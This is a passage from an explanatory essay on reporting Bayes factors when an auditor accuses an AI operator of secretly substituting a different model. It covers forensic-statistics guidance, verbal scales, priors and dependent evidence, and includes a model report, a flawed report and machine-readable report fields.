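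After excluding apparently correct answers from such people, the reviewers found that 7 of the 232 participants who received the explanation (3.0%) changed their odds by the stated ratio, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not receive it (0.7%). If the explanation had no effect, about 9% of such experiments would still show a difference at least this large (Fisher's exact test). Even if the explanation did help, 97% of those who received it did not use the ratio correctly.

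Visual aids have not clearly done better. Nance and Morris gave some of their mock jurors a chart that converted each prior probability into a posterior, but the jurors still changed their estimates too little on average. In another experiment, showing participants the full verbal scale seemed to produce more correct answers, but Morrison and colleagues could not work out how the experimenters had calculated those results from inconsistent answer scales. Explaining the ratio may help, but nobody has shown convincingly that it does. In *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, Perkins quotes Martire as saying she thinks it is still undecided whether the proposed remedies work.

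### What forensic standards ask for

Forensic organisations nevertheless recommend likelihood ratios, because the alternatives have worse logical faults. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), the Royal Statistical Society and the American Statistical Association all support their use. As Morrison and colleagues describe ENFSI's 2015 guideline, an examiner assigns a probability to the findings under each of two competing hypotheses, then divides one probability by the other. The examiner must therefore name both hypotheses, and the procedure has no step for assigning a probability to either hypothesis.

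When the rule is applied to an agent, an accuser can write that three picks of D were 198 times as probable under the substitute policy as under the claimed one, but not that the substitute was probably running. The accuser also cannot report only that the picks had a 0.096% probability under the claimed policy.

A report should also state the limitations of its analysis. The US National Research Council wrote in 2009 that forensic reports and testimony must clearly describe such limitations, with probabilities where possible.

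ENFSI allows examiners to estimate the two probabilities by judgement when they lack data. Morrison and colleagues cite criticism of this practice, including a study in which handwriting examiners' estimates of how common various features were differed from the measured frequencies by 20 percentage points on average. An accuser who estimated tool D's 1% by judgement could easily be wrong by enough to make the Bayes factor meaningless. There is seldom an excuse for relying on judgement when the accused is an agent, since anyone with access to the claimed model can run it through the same situations and count the results.

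### Verbal scales

Many forensic guidelines translate ranges of the ratio into words. The 2025 international standard ISO 21043-4, for example, recommends such expressions alongside numbers or instead of them. The table adapts a scale that Morrison and colleagues base on the ENFSI guideline, and adds what each range would mean for an operator who assigns a 1% prior probability to deviation.

| Bayes factor | Support for deviation relative to no deviation | Posterior from a 1% prior |
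|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | weak | 2% to 9% |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | 9% to 50% |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | 50% to 91% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | 91% to 99% |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong | 99% to 99.99% |
| over 1 million | extremely strong | over 99.99% |

On this scale, the factor of 198 is "moderately strong" support. The support drops to "moderate" if 1% of honest operators use a permitted setting that makes the claimed model pick D as often as the substitute does.

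The boundaries between labels are arbitrary. Factors of 99 and 101 are almost equal but get different labels. Factors of 101 and 999 share a label, even though they raise a 1% prior to 51% and 91% respectively. Labels also cannot be multiplied, so a reader told of two independent findings of "moderate" support knows only that their combined factor is between 100 and 10,000.

A more basic objection is that "strong support for deviation" sounds like a verdict on the operator. Morrison and colleagues argue that such phrases do not express likelihood ratios, because they leave out the probability of the evidence. "The record is much more probable if the agent deviated than if it did not" does express one, but none of the 17 papers tested such wording. ENFSI recommends calculating the likelihood ratio first and then looking up the matching phrase. An accuser who follows this order can print the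 number beside the phrase, and an adjudicator who wants to know what "moderate" means in a particular case should ask for the number.

### Who supplies the prior

A Bayes factor must be combined with a prior, and statisticians disagree about who should supply it. Cuellar argues, as most forensic scientists do, that experts who state a posterior probability exceed their expertise, because they must have formed an opinion about all the other evidence. On this view, the expert should report the Bayes factor, and the judge or jury should multiply it by their own prior odds.

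Mackor and Prakken reply that the line between the ratio and the prior is partly a matter of presentation. An expert can report only that the log is 198 times as probable under the substitute as under the claimed policy. The same expert could instead build the three picks of D into both hypotheses, as Dawid did with the two deaths in the Clark case. With a 1% base rate, about 190 of 100,000 agents would be running the substitute and pick D exactly three times, and about 95 would do so while following the claimed policy. The Bayes factor is then 1, and the prior odds are 2 to 1 in favor of the substitute. An expert who can calculate the 198 also knows how rare the coincidence is, which is half of what is needed to work out these prior odds. Mackor and Prakken therefore recommend that experts on rare events say something about the prior where they can.

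This argument is stronger for AI agents than for most crimes, because the people who can calculate the Bayes factor are often the people who audit endpoints, and they know more about deviation rates than a panel member does. But an accuser who supplies both the Bayes factor and the base rate can choose both to suit the accusation.

*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) presents a framework for journals and conferences that suspect an author or reviewer of breaking rules on AI use. It allows a report in Bayesian form, which gives the prior, the evidence used and missing, and the posterior probability of a violation. The posterior addresses the question the adjudicator has to decide, and the adjudicator doesn't have to multiply the prior odds by the Bayes factor, a step most mock jurors get wrong.

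The report has to state the prior, which is easy to omit. The sample wording from Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia gives a probability of 0.38 for prohibited drafting and warns about short texts, but does not repeat the prior. If the prior was 5%, the Bayes factor was about 12. If the prior was 30%, the factor was only 1.4, and nearly all the suspicion came from the base rate. A reader who sees only 0.38 cannot tell these cases apart or adjust the figure for a different prior.

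Showing posteriors for several priors avoids this. The adjudicator can see how far the verdict depends on the base rate, and the accuser does not have to choose one. But the rows of the table may influence which prior the adjudicator picks. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people who answer on a scale pick a relative position and pay little attention to its numbers. If so, an accuser who listed priors of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% would nudge the adjudicator towards the middle. The rows should therefore span the rates that audits of comparable operators support.

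Cuellar reports that Lund and Iyer objected in 2024 to adopting the expert's factor itself, arguing that Bayesian reasoning does not justify a decision-maker in replacing their own likelihood ratio with someone else's. On this view, the expert should provide information from which the decision-maker can form their own ratio, even if only informally. Cuellar keeps the simpler scheme, in which the decision-maker uses the expert's ratio directly, but thinks the alternative deserves further work.

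The adjudicator observes an accuser's report that the Bayes factor is 198. Suppose one analysis in 1,000 contains a mistake that would have produced this same report whatever the agent had done. The probability of receiving the report is then about 0.191 if the operator ran the substitute and 0.00196 if it did not, so the adjudicator's own factor is about 97. An adjudicator who has replayed the calculation may use 198, while one who knows that the accuser's last three analyses were wrong should use a much lower factor.

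It is probably best to report the Bayes factor, everything needed to recalculate it, and the posteriors for a justified range of priors. The adjudicator should choose the prior, preferably before seeing the factor. This addresses Cuellar's concern about overreach without leaving the adjudicator to do the arithmetic alone.

### A model report

The report below follows this arrangement for the running example. The model names, version and dates are invented.

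| Line | Text |
|---|---|
| Claimed policy | The operator states that the agent runs model M, version 2.1, at temperature 1, with the system prompt it disclosed on 1 March. When M needs weather data, it picks tools A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. |
| Alternative alleged | Model N made every decision. In trial runs of the same situations, N picked D 10% of the time and otherwise chose among A, B and C in the same proportions as M. The accuser named N before opening the log. |
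| Record and selection | All 20 weather decisions from 2 to 8 March: 12 picks of A, three of B, two of C and three of D (at decisions 4, 11 and 17). The accuser fixed the dates and the measure, the number of D picks, before opening the log and tried no others. |
| Bayes factor | Exactly three picks of D have a probability of 19% if N was running and 0.096% if M was running as claimed. The record is 198 times as probable under the allegation. |
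| Other substitutes | The factor would be 6.7 for a substitute that picks D 2% of the time, 62 for one that picks it 5% of the time, and 1.1 for one that picks it half the time. |
| Innocent causes | If 1% of honest operators use a permitted setting that makes M pick D 10% of the time, the factor is 67. If 5% do, it is 18. The accuser does not know the true share. |
| Assumptions | The log is authentic and complete, the decisions are independent, and the tool probabilities are exact. |
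| From prior to posterior | With factors of 198, 67 and 18, a prior of 1% becomes 67%, 40% and 15%. A prior of 10% becomes 96%, 88% and 67%. A prior of 25% becomes 98.5%, 96% and 86%. |
| What the factor does not mean | It does not mean that the odds of deviation are 198 to 1, or that the probability of deviation is 99.5%. It multiplies whatever odds applied before anyone considered this log. |

The line on innocent causes does the most to protect an honest operator, and the operator is best placed to improve it. A configuration history showing that the permitted setting was off would rule out the innocent explanation and restore the figure of 198. If the setting was on, almost no case would remain, because M would then be as likely as N to pick D three times.

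The least realistic assumption is that the tool probabilities are known exactly. Suppose the accuser had run M 5,000 times and seen D 50 times. That is a hundred times as many runs as AgentProv, the audit of tool choices, uses for each situation, but a 95% confidence interval for D's probability would still run from about 0.74% to 1.3%. Across that interval, the Bayes factor falls from about 460 to about 90. If M really picks D 3% of the time, the factor is only 10. In a real case, the report should give the number of trial runs and the resulting range for the factor.

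The positions of the three picks affect how plausible it is to assume they are independent. If they had come at decisions 4, 5 and 6, an obvious innocent explanation would be that the agent repeats its last choice. That explanation is less likely if the picks are spread over the log.

### A bad report on the same log

Read from top to bottom, the left column is the kind of report that an adjudicator should send back.

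| Accuser's sentence | Error |
|---|---|
| "The agent was supposed to be running model M." | Without a version, settings and a system prompt, nobody can calculate the claimed probabilities. |
| "Reading the log, we noticed that it used a very rare tool three times." | The accuser found the pattern by searching, and does not disclose how much of the log they searched or what else would have caught their eye. |
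| "There is a 0.1% chance that M produced this." | This is the prosecutor's fallacy. The 0.1% is the chance of such a log if M was running. |
| "The log is 253 times more probable if another model was running." | The accuser chose the imaginary substitute that fits this log best, after reading it, and names no real model that behaves that way. |
| "An audit of the agent's tool choices adds a factor of 15, which makes 3,795." | One hidden system prompt could have caused both results, so the factors cannot simply be multiplied. |
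| "We know of no innocent explanation." | Not knowing of one does not give it a probability of zero. |
| "This is very strong support for substitution," | The scale's label for 3,795 is "strong", and the sentence does not mention the hypothesis that substitution is being compared with. |
| "and the odds are 3,795 to 1 that the operator cheated." | The accuser has treated the factor as posterior odds. "Cheated" also alleges intent, for which the log is no evidence. |

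The arithmetic in several of these sentences is correct, so checking the calculations would not expose their errors. The adjudicator has to ask what each number is the probability of, and when the accuser chose the hypothesis it depends on.

### Combining several factors

Many cases will involve more than one piece of evidence. As Mackor and Prakken explain, the posterior odds after one item can serve as the prior odds for the next, so the Bayes factors multiply, provided that the items are statistically independent. Here that means they must be independent under each hypothesis. If the agent deviated, one item must not change the probability of the other, and the same must hold if it did not.

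When the items are dependent, the calculation needs a different factor for the later item:

$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \bar{H})} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \bar{H})} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \bar{H})}$$

The last fraction compares how probable the later item is under each hypothesis, given the earlier one. It can be far smaller than the later item's Bayes factor on its own.

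Suppose the accuser finds another log of 20 decisions by the same agent, again with exactly three picks of D, and that 1% of honest operators use the permitted setting. Each log has a Bayes factor of 67 by itself, and multiplying the two gives about 4,400. But if an honest operator's agent has produced one such log, there is a two-thirds chance that the operator uses the setting, which would make another such log quite likely. Given the first log, the second has a factor of only 1.5, so the two together have a factor of about 100, and multiplying their separate factors makes the evidence look 44 times stronger than it is.

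A different kind of evidence, such as an invoice from the supplier of a cheaper model, would add much more than this extra log, because an innocent setting would not explain the invoice.

Often nobody knows the conditional probabilities. For two audits, an auditor can estimate them by counting how often both flag the same endpoint when the models are known, as in the earlier comparison of MET and RUT. Without such counts, the adjudicator can ask both sides to list innocent causes that could explain more than one item, then calculate a combined factor that accounts for the most likely ones. If they can't do this, using a single factor is usually safer than multiplying, as long as the accuser doesn't choose the largest one after seeing the results.

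### Reports for a program

A program that decides cases automatically could make the same mistake as the mock jurors. If a field called "score" or "likelihood" contains 198, the program or a language model reading the file may treat that number as the odds of deviation. The fields below are meant to prevent this. Their design is inferred from the errors people make and from the arithmetic, and no experiment directly supports it.

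| Field | Content in the running example | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| `hypothesis_deviation`, `hypothesis_honest` | N made every decision; M ran as claimed | Judging the record against an unnamed alternative |
| `p_record_if_deviation`, `p_record_if_honest` | 0.190; 0.00096 | Reading either number as the probability of a hypothesis |
| `multiply_prior_odds_by` | 198, with 67 and 18 for the innocent causes | Reading the factor as posterior odds |
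| `prior_odds`, `prior_source` | Empty until the adjudicator fills them in | Assuming even odds without saying so |
| `posterior_odds` | Calculated by the program; empty while the prior is empty | Accepting the accuser's own conclusion |
| `evidence_ids` | The log's identifier | Counting one log in both the prior and the factor |
| `shared_causes` | Permitted setting; hidden system prompt | Multiplying dependent factors |
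| `missing_evidence` | Configuration history; seeds | Treating an incomplete file as complete |

A field named for its use, such as `multiply_prior_odds_by`, is harder to misread than one named "likelihood ratio", a phrase that even people confuse with the odds of guilt. Ordinary code should do the multiplication and check that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the factor. If the prior is missing, the program should return "undecidable" instead of a verdict.

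The program's rules also need their own fields. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia sketch a machine-readable policy that includes the highest acceptable rate of false accusations, the possible sanctions, the standard of evidence for each, and a route of appeal. They want the institution to set the maximum error rate before it sees any cases, because only then can it choose the number honestly. Their sanctions escalate from no action to a request for clarification, a structured disclosure request, human review, and finally a penalty, which a detector's report alone can never justify.

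Given the model report, a program following such rules would ask for the configuration history before proceeding. It should also send the operator all the fields. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia point out that an accused person can answer a report that states its hypotheses and calibration, but has nothing specific to dispute in a bare score. With the fields, the operator can dispute the 1% for tool D, the choice of model N, or the share of honest operators with the permitted setting, and the program can recalculate the factor after each challenge.
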